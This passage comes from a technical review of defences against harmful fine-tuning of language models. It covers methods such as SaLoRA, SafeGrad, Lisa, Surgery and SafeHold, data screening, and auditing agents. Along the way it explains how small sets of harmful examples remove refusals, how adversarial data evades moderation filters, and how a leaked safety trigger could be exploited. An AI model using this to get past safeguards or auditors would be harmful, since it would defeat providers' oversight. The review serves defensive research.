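At the start rₜ = 1, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a target token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times more likely therefore has a weight of 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in positions two to five and 0.89 after that, so the model soon stops learning new openings but keeps learning the rest of the answer.

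When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, constrained fine-tuning cut the share of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. With data that teaches absolute obedience, it cut the share from 79.5% to 8.1%. It also helped with harmless data. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised the share to 23.4%, while constrained training raised it to 3.2%. When the customer's task was school mathematics, constrained training lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% on Llama but did not lower it on Gemma-1.1-7B.

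This method has trouble with tasks that have very short answers. *Surgery* retested it on Llama-3-8B with film reviews, where 10% of the data was harmful. The method lowered the harmful score only from 34.2% to 29.3%, and accuracy on the reviews dropped from 94.5% to 87.8%. The design probably caused the drop in accuracy directly, because a one-word label lies entirely within the five tokens that the method protects. On mathematics, where answers are longer, the harmful score fell from 27.6% to 17.6% and accuracy rose slightly.

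*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses the tokens to protect by their identity instead of their position. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base version give to each token on harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

A provider could freeze any weights responsible for refusals during fine-tuning. According to Huang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues tried this in early 2024 by freezing the safety-critical parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuning the rest on varying numbers of Alpaca examples, but this did not prevent the loss of safety. Wei and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen parts.

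A toy model shows how that can happen. Suppose it has a frozen safety weight, a = 2, and an ordinary weight, b = 0, and refuses whenever a + b is greater than 1. Training that rewards compliance can lower b to −2. The sum is then 0, so the model complies even though a has not changed. Poppi and colleagues' later study of multilingual models also supported the conjecture.

Several teams have since tried variations on this idea. SPPFT freezes particular layers. Freeze+ sorts the model's units into those that serve safety, usefulness, both or neither, and freezes the safety-critical ones. ML-LR finds a robust subset of modules and gives the others a smaller learning rate, without freezing any. All three papers report less damage to safety, which need not contradict Wei and colleagues. Freezing more of the model leaves fewer ways around the frozen parts, but also less room to learn the customer's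 task. Freeze+ was tested on harmless data, so it may not work against a customer who is trying to remove the refusals.

### Keeping updates away from safety directions

A provider can also leave every weight trainable but restrict the direction in which the model's activity or weights change. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) apply this to the activity inside each layer. They trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it was processing a harmful request with a safe answer. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than ten points in every layer, so fine-tuning had changed the features that distinguish such requests.

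LoRA adds a correction BA to a layer's weights. SaLoRA adds CBA instead, where C is a fixed matrix:

C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix. The columns of U are the 32 main directions of the layer's output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. Multiplying by C removes everything along those directions, so training cannot change the layer's output along them for a given input. Training can still change the output of earlier layers in other directions, which changes this layer's input, so the protection for the model as a whole is only approximate.

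The team fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, which contains no deliberately harmful examples. With LoRA matrices of rank 32, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from no harmful answers to 31.7% under ordinary LoRA, 14.5% under Safe LoRA, which corrects the weights after training, and 4.4% under SaLoRA. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the test prompts even before fine-tuning, and to 36.5% after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. Preparing the matrices took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours of training. SaLoRA also needs starting values for A and B computed from the customer's data. Without them, it learned the customer's task less well than ordinary LoRA.

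These results concern accidental damage, since the fine-tuning data was harmless. Defending against a customer who uploads harmful examples is harder. The prompts used to build C and those used to test safety both came from AdvBench.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version and call the result the alignment direction. Moving a model some way along this direction largely preserved its refusals, whereas much smaller moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning destroyed them. AsFT therefore penalises the part of each update that is at right angles to the alignment direction. Its tests include harmful examples.

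When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of news classification, AsFT reduced the harmful score from 21.5% with ordinary training to 4.1%, at nearly the same accuracy. These scores are averages over datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples. With mathematics as the task and 10% harmful data, AsFT reduced the score from 56.0% to 14.4%, so the harmful score depended heavily on the task.

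The explanation for these results is less convincing than the results themselves. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But in a space with millions of dimensions, nearly any two unrelated directions are close to a right angle, and the random directions they tried had a similarity of only 0.008. If harmless updates are also nearly at right angles, the penalty applies to almost all of every update, and AsFT may work largely by limiting how far the weights move in general. Their control experiment fits this reading, because penalising movement along the alignment direction made no difference to the harmful score, as expected if updates hardly move in that direction.

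AsFT also needs the base model. Providers have the base versions of their own models, and many developers of open-weight models publish theirs. One version of AsFT works without the base model by estimating the harmful direction from harmful data. This version's harmful score averaged 9.0% across datasets of different sizes, compared with 3.2% for the standard version and 14.8% with no defence.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

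SaLoRA and AsFT fix the forbidden directions before training starts. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, check for a conflict at every step. They compute one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and another on safety examples, g_align. If the product g_user · g_align is negative, a step that helps the customer's task makes the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

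g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

and updates the model with g′_user + ρ g_align, where ρ sets the weight of the safety examples. If there is no conflict, it uses g_user unchanged.

Take g_user = (1, −5) and g_align = (1, 1). Their product is 1 − 5 = −4, so they conflict. The squared length of g_align is 2, which gives

g′_user = (1, −5) − (−4/2)(1, 1) = (3, −3)

This is at right angles to g_align, because their dot product is 3 − 3 = 0. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (4, −2). The table shows how a step of size 0.01 changes each loss when using this gradient and when using the sum of the two original gradients.

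| | Gradient used | Change in the customer's loss | Change in the alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | (2, −4) | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| SafeGrad | (4, −2) | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The simple sum learns the customer's task faster but weakens the refusals. SafeGrad gives up some of that speed and strengthens them.

Yi and colleagues found that the conflict grows with the share of harmful data. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 at 25% and −0.16 when all of the data was harmful. SafeGrad also changes the alignment loss. It trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than to produce a fixed refusal. These probabilities carry more information per example. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with this loss and 31.5% with the usual one.

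The main test fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 film reviews, with up to a quarter replaced by harmful examples. At 25%, the harmful score was 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2% with SafeGrad, and accuracy was almost the same. The projection may not account for most of this difference. At a cosine of −0.05, the conflicting part is only about 5% of the length of the customer's gradient, and SafeGrad also uses a full safety gradient at every step.

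SafeGrad's extra gradient and comparison with the original model add to the memory and time needed for training. Yi and colleagues measured 27.7 gigabyte-hours of graphics memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. A version with the usual alignment loss needed only 14.4, but its harmful score was 11.7% when a fifth of the data was harmful, compared with 4.4% for the full version. In the tests for *Surgery*, which updated all the weights of Llama-3-8B on mathematics with 10% harmful data, SafeGrad lowered the harmful score only from 27.6% to 18.5% and took almost eight times as long as ordinary training. The two teams used different models, judges and training methods, so the gap between their results has several possible causes.

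### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

SafeGrad builds on an older, simpler idea used in SafeInstr (September 2023), which adds harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's dataset and trains the model on the combined data, so that the loss also covers refusals.

The larger the customer's dataset, the more safety examples the provider has to add for the same effect. Huang and colleagues, some of whom developed the Lisa method, give this as the motivation for it. If a provider adds one safety example for every ten of the customer's, a job with 1,000 examples needs 100 more and a job with 100,000 needs 10,000, and the extra computation grows in proportion.

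Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. It trains for some steps on safety examples, then for some steps on the customer's data, and repeats. A long spell on the customer's data could carry the model far from where the safety examples left it, so each phase also has a proximal term, a penalty on drift. Its usual form is

(ρ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

where w is the current weights, w₀ is the weights at the end of the previous phase and ρ sets the strength. With ρ = 0, nothing limits the drift within a phase. A very large ρ keeps the model safe but stops it from learning.

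Yi and colleagues tested both methods with Gemma-3-4B and film reviews, giving every defence 100 safety examples. The table shows the harmful score as the share of harmful data rises.

| Fine-tuning method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
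| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

SafeInstr was as good as SafeGrad when 5% of the dataset was harmful (50 examples) and the provider added twice as many safe examples. At 25% (250 harmful examples), the safe examples could no longer compensate. A provider doesn't know the harmful share in advance. It could add many more safe examples to every job, but that brings back the overhead that Lisa was meant to avoid.

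Lisa did worse than SafeInstr here, but its results vary a great deal between studies. In the *Surgery* tests on mathematics with 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score of Llama-3-8B from 27.6% to 14.8%, a better result than SafeGrad's, but raised the score of Gemma2-9B from 27.3% to 32.2%. Lisa also showed no efficiency advantage in these small tests. With 1,000 examples, it took 0.42 hours, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training, and used 50% more memory. The claimed advantage is for much larger datasets, where these studies did not measure it.

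The Paraphrase method rewrites the safety examples to imitate the customer's task and prompting style. Huang and colleagues think this might improve protection further, presumably because a model can otherwise learn to refuse harmful requests in the format of the safety examples but comply with them in the customer's format.

### Using different prompts for training and for use

A deployed model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Two methods from February 2024 use this prompt to keep what the model learns from the customer separate from how it behaves once deployed.

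PTST, short for "pure tuning, safe testing", leaves safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adds them when people use the model. Because the model learns the customer's task, and any habit of complying with harmful requests, under a different prompt from the one used after deployment, its earlier refusals are more likely to survive. The provider doesn't need safety data or changes to the training algorithm.

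Backdoor-enhanced alignment (BEA) deliberately links safe behaviour to the prompt. A backdoor attack trains a model to behave badly only when a secret phrase appears, and BEA uses the same mechanism to make the model refuse harmful questions. The provider adds harmful questions with safe answers to the fine-tuning data, with a secret trigger in the system prompt of each one. The model learns a strong connection between the trigger and refusing, and the provider then adds the trigger to every conversation.

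In Yi and colleagues' test with Gemma-3-4B, PTST and BEA (there called BESA) both held up better than SafeInstr as the share of harmful data rose. When that share went from 5% to 25%, the harmful score rose from 3.7% to 19.7% with PTST and from 5.0% to 22.5% with BEA. But BEA did not transfer reliably to other models. Its average harmful score over the same range was 6.0% on Llama-3-8B but 42.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, where the trigger had hardly any effect compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which gave 45.5%. PTST was more consistent, with averages between 9.8% and 16.3% on the three models. It lowered accuracy slightly, by about four points on news classification with Gemma, perhaps because the model had to do the task under a prompt it had not seen in training.

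Both methods depend on the provider controlling the prompt in every conversation. Neither requires the model to be safe under the prompt it saw in training, so harmful behaviour can remain in the weights and reappear when the safety prompt is missing. BEA's trigger must also stay secret, because a customer who knew it could upload examples that pair it with harmful answers and teach the model to give such answers when the trigger is present.

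### Steering the model's attention

*Surgery*, from February 2026, restricts a more specific part of the model's internal activity. In a transformer, each token takes in information from other tokens through attention, and many attention heads do this in parallel. Heads often place much of their attention on one token, usually the first, even if its meaning is irrelevant. Researchers call this an attention sink.

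The team measured how much attention each head gives to the sink, once on harmful questions with harmful answers and once on harmful questions with refusals. The first figure minus the second is the head's sink divergence, d_h. About half of the heads had a positive value. When the team raised the share of harmful data in fine-tuning, more heads became positive. Surgery therefore minimises

f(w) + λ × (average over all heads of max(0, d_h))

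where f is the loss on the customer's data. With two heads at 0.2 and −0.3, the average is 0.1, because the negative head adds nothing. Training pushes the positive head down and leaves the other alone.

On Llama-3-8B with 1,000 mathematics examples, 10% of them harmful, Surgery lowered the harmful score from 27.6% to 8.9%. Accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 64.7% for ordinary training. Doubling the harmful share to 20% hardly changed the harmful score. The method added 0.05 hours to a run of 0.19 hours. It requires harmful answers as well as refusals. The defender's examples came from the same collection as the attacker's.

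The case that these heads cause the harmful behaviour is less convincing. With Lisa as the training method, raising the harmful share from zero to a half increased the number of positive heads only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of switching off the positive heads. Harmfulness falls according to its summary but rises according to its detailed description. The defence can still work even if this explanation is wrong.

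The learning rate was a bigger problem than the share of harmful data. The table shows the harmful score and mathematics accuracy at the standard learning rate and at ten times that rate.

| Fine-tuning method | Harmful score, rate 0.000005 | Accuracy | Harmful score, rate 0.00005 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.6% | 64.7% | 43.2% | 8.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 17.6% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 6.2% |
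| AsFT | 16.1% | 68.2% | 19.3% | 71.7% |
| SafeGrad | 18.5% | 65.3% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Lisa | 14.8% | 69.5% | 27.9% | 14.7% |
| Surgery | 8.9% | 68.5% | 23.3% | 6.2% |

At the higher learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning failed at the customer's task too, so a customer would have noticed and chosen another setting. Only AsFT still produced a useful model, as a general limit on how far the weights can move would. At a tenth of the standard rate, Surgery's harmful score was 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. A service that lets customers set the learning rate would have to restrict the range or adjust the defence's strength to match.

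### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Most of these defences define safety as refusing harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a wider problem, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Such data can pass a content filter because nothing in it looks like a harmful request.

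Emergent misalignment is also difficult for the methods above, because a safety set made of harmful questions and refusals may not represent the behaviour that changes. SafeGrad, for example, removes only what conflicts with its safety examples, and insecure code might not conflict with them much. A general restriction on how far the model moves should depend less on guessing the form of the harm. In 2026, Kaczér and colleagues studied in-training defences against emergent misalignment, including regularisation towards a reference model and the preservation of internal features, the second of which is similar to LDIFS. These would be the most sensible first defence here, though any penalty strong enough to stop unexpected changes may also stop changes that the customer wants.

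In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of spread with openly harmful data. They fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 300 harmful examples from one of three sources, two about computer security and one general. The general examples most weakened the model's refusal of malicious programming requests, 98.5% of which succeeded on one test. A provider therefore can't choose its safety examples based only on the subject of the customer's data.

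### A defence for code generation

Tian and colleagues' own defence, SafeHold, combines two of the older ideas, protecting the start of the answer and training on refusals. They first studied what harmful fine-tuning removes, and found that the fine-tuned models still held information about whether a request was harmful but no longer acted on it. In three models that complied with at least 97% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

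Starting with a refusal also did not guarantee a safe response. For 32 requests examined in one fine-tuned model, the probability of starting with a refusal was at least 90%. In 22 of these cases, the model began to refuse and then supplied harmful content. This is a problem for any defence that protects only the first few tokens.

SafeHold uses eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal of two sentences. At every update it minimises

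L_user + 0.6 L_anchor + L_refusal

L_user is the loss on the customer's data. L_anchor measures how far the probabilities for the first token of the model's answers to the eight prompts have moved from the original model's. L_refusal is the model's error on every token of the fixed refusal. The provider stores the original probabilities once, so training doesn't need a second copy of the model. The defence adds no computation when people use the model.

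The team fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates and tested them on three sets of malicious programming requests. The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded and what happened when it left out parts of the method.

| Safety terms in training | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token probabilities only | 71.9% |
| First-token probabilities and first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
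| Whole refusal only | 43.3% |
| First-token probabilities and whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Training on the rest of the refusal made a large difference, as the earlier experiment suggested it would. Lisa was the best of the five competing defences, at 47.4%. Before any fine-tuning, the models complied with 52.0% of the requests, so SafeHold made them safer than they were originally. It works partly as extra safety training for models that were poor at refusing malicious programming requests.

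The ratio of safe to harmful text probably explains some of its strength. Each update used one of the customer's examples and all eight safety prompts, whereas SafeInstr had 100 safety examples for 1,000 of the customer's in Yi and colleagues' test. The extra safety text also means each update takes more computation. The main tests used only harmful data, so they don't show whether the models could still learn a legitimate customer's task. The models' score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, rose from 41.9% to 48.4%, which shows that they kept their general coding ability.

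One of the other measurements is hard to believe. Undefended models, which complied with 95% of harmful requests, reportedly refused 59% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 2.7% for SafeHold. A model trained to comply with everything should not refuse so often, so the comparison may reflect a fault in the set-up or the judge.

SafeHold is also sensitive to the weight on its refusal loss. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 34.8% of harmful requests succeeded with the standard weight of 1, compared with 69.7% when the weight was halved and 59.2% when it was doubled. The weight therefore needs careful tuning for each model. However, the component tests used a single random seed, so part of the standard setting's advantage could be chance.

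## Screening training data and auditing the fine-tuned model

SafeGrad, Lisa and similar methods train on whatever the customer uploads and try to limit the damage. A provider can instead keep harmful examples out of training or reduce their influence. It can also test the fine-tuned model and refuse to deploy it if it fails.

### What a moderation filter lets through

The simplest screen is a moderation model, which labels text as harmful or harmless. The provider runs it on every uploaded example and deletes whatever it flags. Huang and colleagues found that one such model, released with the BeaverTails dataset, missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

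Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches about 923 of the harmful ones and misses about 77. It also deletes about 328 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so about a quarter of what it removes is harmless.

Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only 10 harmful examples, and Yang and colleagues used 100 in *Shadow Alignment*. Those datasets contained only harmful examples, whereas the 77 that remain after filtering would make up 0.9% of the data. Dilution helps, but a provider can't rely on it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial, and fine-tuning on it still made GPT-4.1 answer harmful requests. They chose those examples for their effect, so 77 examples that a filter missed at random would probably do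 less harm. But an attacker can also pick examples that the filter is likely to miss.

False alarms limit how strict the provider can be. If errors were independent, an honest customer with 100 harmless examples would have only a 2.5% chance of having none flagged. Rejecting every job with a flagged example would turn away nearly everyone, so the provider has to delete flagged examples or tolerate some of them.

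### What providers say they check

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google began filtering customers' data after the first attack studies. If a customer's job fails Microsoft's data check, Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm it found and does not charge for the job.

OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service, has used checks before and after training. In a post on its forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file because, according to the error message, it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that violate them. The words "too many" suggest a threshold. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none, so the fine-tuning check seems to be stricter or to look for other things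 as well.

In another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The fine-tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests, even when the customer used a dataset that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent further failures like this, which suggests that the failure was a false alarm.

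A filter can also correctly detect harmful content but block a legitimate use of it. Ayala's (2025) question on Microsoft's forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because 70 examples contained violence. The organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on deployed models, but the check on training data still applied.

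These are individual complaints, so they show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. Companies publish little about the accuracy of their checks.

### Outliers in the model's internal activity

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, look for harmful examples in the model's internal activity. Their method, SAFT, runs each example through the model and records a vector of numbers from one layer. It subtracts the average vector, then finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. Example i gets the score

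sᵢ = (zᵢ · v)²

where zᵢ is its vector after the subtraction. If v is (1, 0), an example at (3, 1) scores 9 and one at (−1, 2) scores 1. SAFT deletes every example above a threshold, which the team set with the help of 100 labelled examples.

The method assumes that harmful examples lie further out along v than harmless ones. This is plausible if harmfulness is the main difference between the examples. In a dataset that mixes two languages, v might separate the languages instead.

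Even under favourable conditions, with all the data from BeaverTails, SAFT was not very accurate. In a set of 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful, it flagged 982, of which 530 were harmful. It missed the other 370 harmful examples and removed 452 harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the harmful score of Llama-2's chat version was 29.6%, compared with 40.9% without filtering and 37.5% after random deletion of the same number of examples. Asking the language model whether each example was harmful detected less harmful data than random guessing did.

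### Harm that labels miss

When Choi and colleagues used the dataset's own labels to remove all 900 harmful examples, the harmful score was still 32.0%, so perfect labelling would not have solved the problem. They conclude that some examples labelled harmless also weaken safety, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary instruction data can erode refusals. According to a 2024 policy brief on that study from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, moderation tools did not flag the examples that taught the model to obey. Choi and colleagues also conclude that SAFT removes some of the harmless-labelled examples that weaken safety, but the evidence is thin, since SAFT's harmful score of 29.6% is only 2.4 points lower.

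A dataset can be harmful as a whole even if each example in it is harmless. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on eight attack datasets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. Most of the examples it did flag came from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset that the team had used as a base for two of the attacks. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer but none of the adversarial examples the team had mixed into it.

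### Selecting data by its effect on safety

A provider can judge an example by what it does to the model instead of by what it contains. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, look for the weighting of the customer's data that leaves the trained model with the lowest loss on a set of safe examples:

min over ω of (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); safeⱼ)

where θ*(ω) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is one of the customer's N examples, σᵢ(ω) is its weight, and ω is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the weights. θ*(ω) is the model trained on the weighted data, and M is the number of safe examples.

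Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every change in the weights, so SEAL adjusts the weights and the model together. The full version trains two copies of the model, one on the customer's data alone and one on that data plus the safe examples. If an example has a loss of 3.0 under the copy trained with safe examples and 0.5 under the other, fitting it probably conflicts with staying safe, and SEAL lowers its rank. The provider then keeps the top-ranked examples and fine-tunes the original model on them. To save computation in its experiments, the team left out the copy trained on the customer's data alone and assumed that its loss would be close to zero.

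The main dataset had 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept 80% of it. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset, so a 50% win rate means no difference. On harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 69.3% of comparisons when fine-tuned with SEAL, 64.5% with SafeInstr and 56.3% with a random 80% of the data. Combining SEAL and SafeInstr raised the win rate to 77.3%. These win rates are relative, so they do not show how many answers were still harmful.

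The test was also easier than screening a real customer's data would be. SEAL kept 80% of the dataset, which was almost exactly the harmless share, but a provider would not know that share. The "safe" examples and the harmless instructions both came from SlimOrca, while the unsafe examples came from elsewhere, so SEAL could have done well by recognising the source.

A comparison on another model, Merlinite-7B, shows how much of the benefit came from training on less data. In these runs, a smaller model, Phi-3, ranked the examples. Fine-tuning on the full dataset took 16 hours, and the gains are in percentage points over that baseline.

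| Data kept | Gain in safety | Gain on the customer's task | Time to rank the data | Time to fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, chosen by SEAL | 19.1 | 5.8 | 20 h | 13 h |
| 80%, random | 5.0 | 5.0 | none | 13 h |
| 20%, chosen by SEAL | 14.2 | 3.3 | 20 h | 3 h |
| 20%, random | 15.2 | 2.9 | none | 3 h |

At 80%, SEAL's choice of examples was clearly safer than a random selection, but at 20% a random selection was just as safe and needed no ranking. Ranking also took longer than the fine-tuning. That is acceptable if many jobs reuse the same dataset, but most customers of a fine-tuning service supply their own data.

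### Learning a weight for each example

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use almost the same weight update but do everything in one training run. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) trains the model on the provider's safety examples and the customer's weighted examples together, adjusting the example weights as it goes, and the customer gets the resulting model. BDS is Bayesian because it treats both the example weights and the model's parameters as uncertain. It adds random noise to each update so that training samples from the likely values instead of settling on one.

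Leaving out the noise and constants, the number behind example i's weight changes in proportion to

−σᵢ (ℓᵢ − Σₖ σₖ ℓₖ)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the example, σᵢ is its current weight, and the sum is the weighted average loss. Take three examples with weights of 1/3 and losses of 1, 1 and 4. The average is 2, so the changes are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. The example with the high loss loses influence, and the other two gain it. Harmful examples tend to have high losses because the model is learning to refuse such requests at the same time.

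The comparison with the average is essential. When Hu and colleagues tried weights that did not have to add up to one, every loss lowered its own weight until the model was learning almost nothing from the customer's data.

The main test of BDS fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 film reviews with a varying share of harmful data. Its harmful score averaged 1.3% over shares from 0% to 20%, compared with 10.9% for Booster and 21.9% for Lisa, and its accuracy was slightly higher. At 90% harmful data, BDS scored 1.5% and Booster 75.9%. The BDS score stayed below 2% with only 100 safety examples. When the task was general instructions, where Booster had barely helped, BDS scored 2.3%. The figures for Booster up to 20% match those in Booster's own paper, so a poor re-implementation can't explain the gap.

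It is less clear that the weights produced this result. When all of the customer's data was harmful, the score was still only 1.8%. The weights add up to one, so they can shift influence among harmful examples but cannot remove it. The protection in that case probably came from the safety examples, which BDS trains on throughout. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the same mixture with equal weights, which would have separated the two effects. As in most of these studies, the safety examples and the harmful data came from the same collection, although Hu and colleagues report scores of around 1% against other kinds of attack.

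A high loss can also mean that an example is difficult or unusual. BDS might therefore give less weight to the rare cases that an honest customer most wants the model to learn. Average accuracy did not fall on any of the four tasks in the main tests, but an average could hide lower accuracy on rare cases.

Learning a separate weight for every example has to be repeated for each new dataset. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained a small network of 125 million parameters to predict the weights. Without retraining the network, they obtained harmful scores of 2.5% on film reviews that were not in its training data and 2.8% on news classification.

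### Preparing the model to recognise harmful examples

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) base the weights on the model's own tendency to refuse. For each example, they compare the probability of the customer's answer, yᵢ, with that of a standard refusal, y_r:

rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(y_r | xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the question and π is the probability the model assigns. The weights within a batch are proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ), and τ controls how sharply they differ. With τ = 1, a harmless example with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −2 would get weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

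This weighting works only while the model is still more likely to refuse the harmful question than to answer it. Any harmful example that gets through makes refusals less likely, which raises the weights of other harmful examples and lets more of them through. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add two terms to the earlier safety training.

The first term keeps the harmful loss flat around the released weights, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients when fine-tuning begins. It is Booster's penalty with a strength that adjusts at every step. The second term simulates one harmful update and trains the model to refuse even with the damaged weights. This should keep r low for harmful examples after some of them have affected the model.

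The team added the parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples of which 80% were school mathematics and 20% were harmful.

| Method | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With flat harmful loss and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With flat harmful loss, weighting and refusals after simulated damage (Antibody) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

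Each part helped, and training the damaged model to refuse also recovered some of the accuracy that weighting had reduced. Antibody's harmful score was also below 2% on film reviews and news classification. On general instructions it was 24.2%, much worse than Lisa's 11.4%. That result comes from a single run with 100 passes over the data instead of 20, and the longer training may partly explain it. Over all four tasks, Antibody averaged 7.0%, compared with 15.3% for Lisa and 19.0% for Booster.

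Antibody's weights also add up to one within each batch, so a batch containing only harmful examples would still train the model on harm. The tests used at most 25% harmful data. The method keeps any excessive caution in the original model. If that model would refuse a legitimate question about violence, Antibody gives the example little weight, and Ayala's organisation would have much the same problem as with a filter.

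### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues leave the data and the training unchanged and audit the whole fine-tuning job before deployment. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can read individual examples, get a summary of the full dataset, send the same prompt to both models, run code, and test a model on 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to patterns it finds in the data. The auditor chooses which tools to use and in what order, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

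Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original lets the auditor attribute differences in their answers to the fine-tuning. Reading the training data helps the auditor choose revealing questions. Several of the attacked models looked fairly safe on the standard harmful requests and gave clearly harmful answers only when the questions matched their training.

The team tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless jobs, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set, and more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows the share of attack audits that scored above a threshold set to allow a given rate of false alarms.

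| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits and a final auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Training data, questions to both models and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
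| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%, which the paper's conclusion rounds down to 50%. The weak result for the standard requests matters to providers because a fixed set of harmful questions is the obvious way to test a fine-tuned model.

A 1% false-alarm rate here means one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tuning jobs. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the audits covered only five different jobs. When the auditor had all its tools, allowing no false alarms cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Detection barely changed in two of the set-ups with fewer tools, so their results are more dependable, even though their detection rates at 1% false alarms are lower.

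The harmless jobs were deliberately difficult, so false alarms were probably more common than they would be among ordinary customers. One job taught the model Kashmiri, and another used insecure code for teaching. Some of the high scores had a real basis, since the Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. But the auditor also rated a harmless job on proteins and disease as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also note that a capable enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, and may then blame the fine-tuning.

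### False alarms in a service with many honest customers

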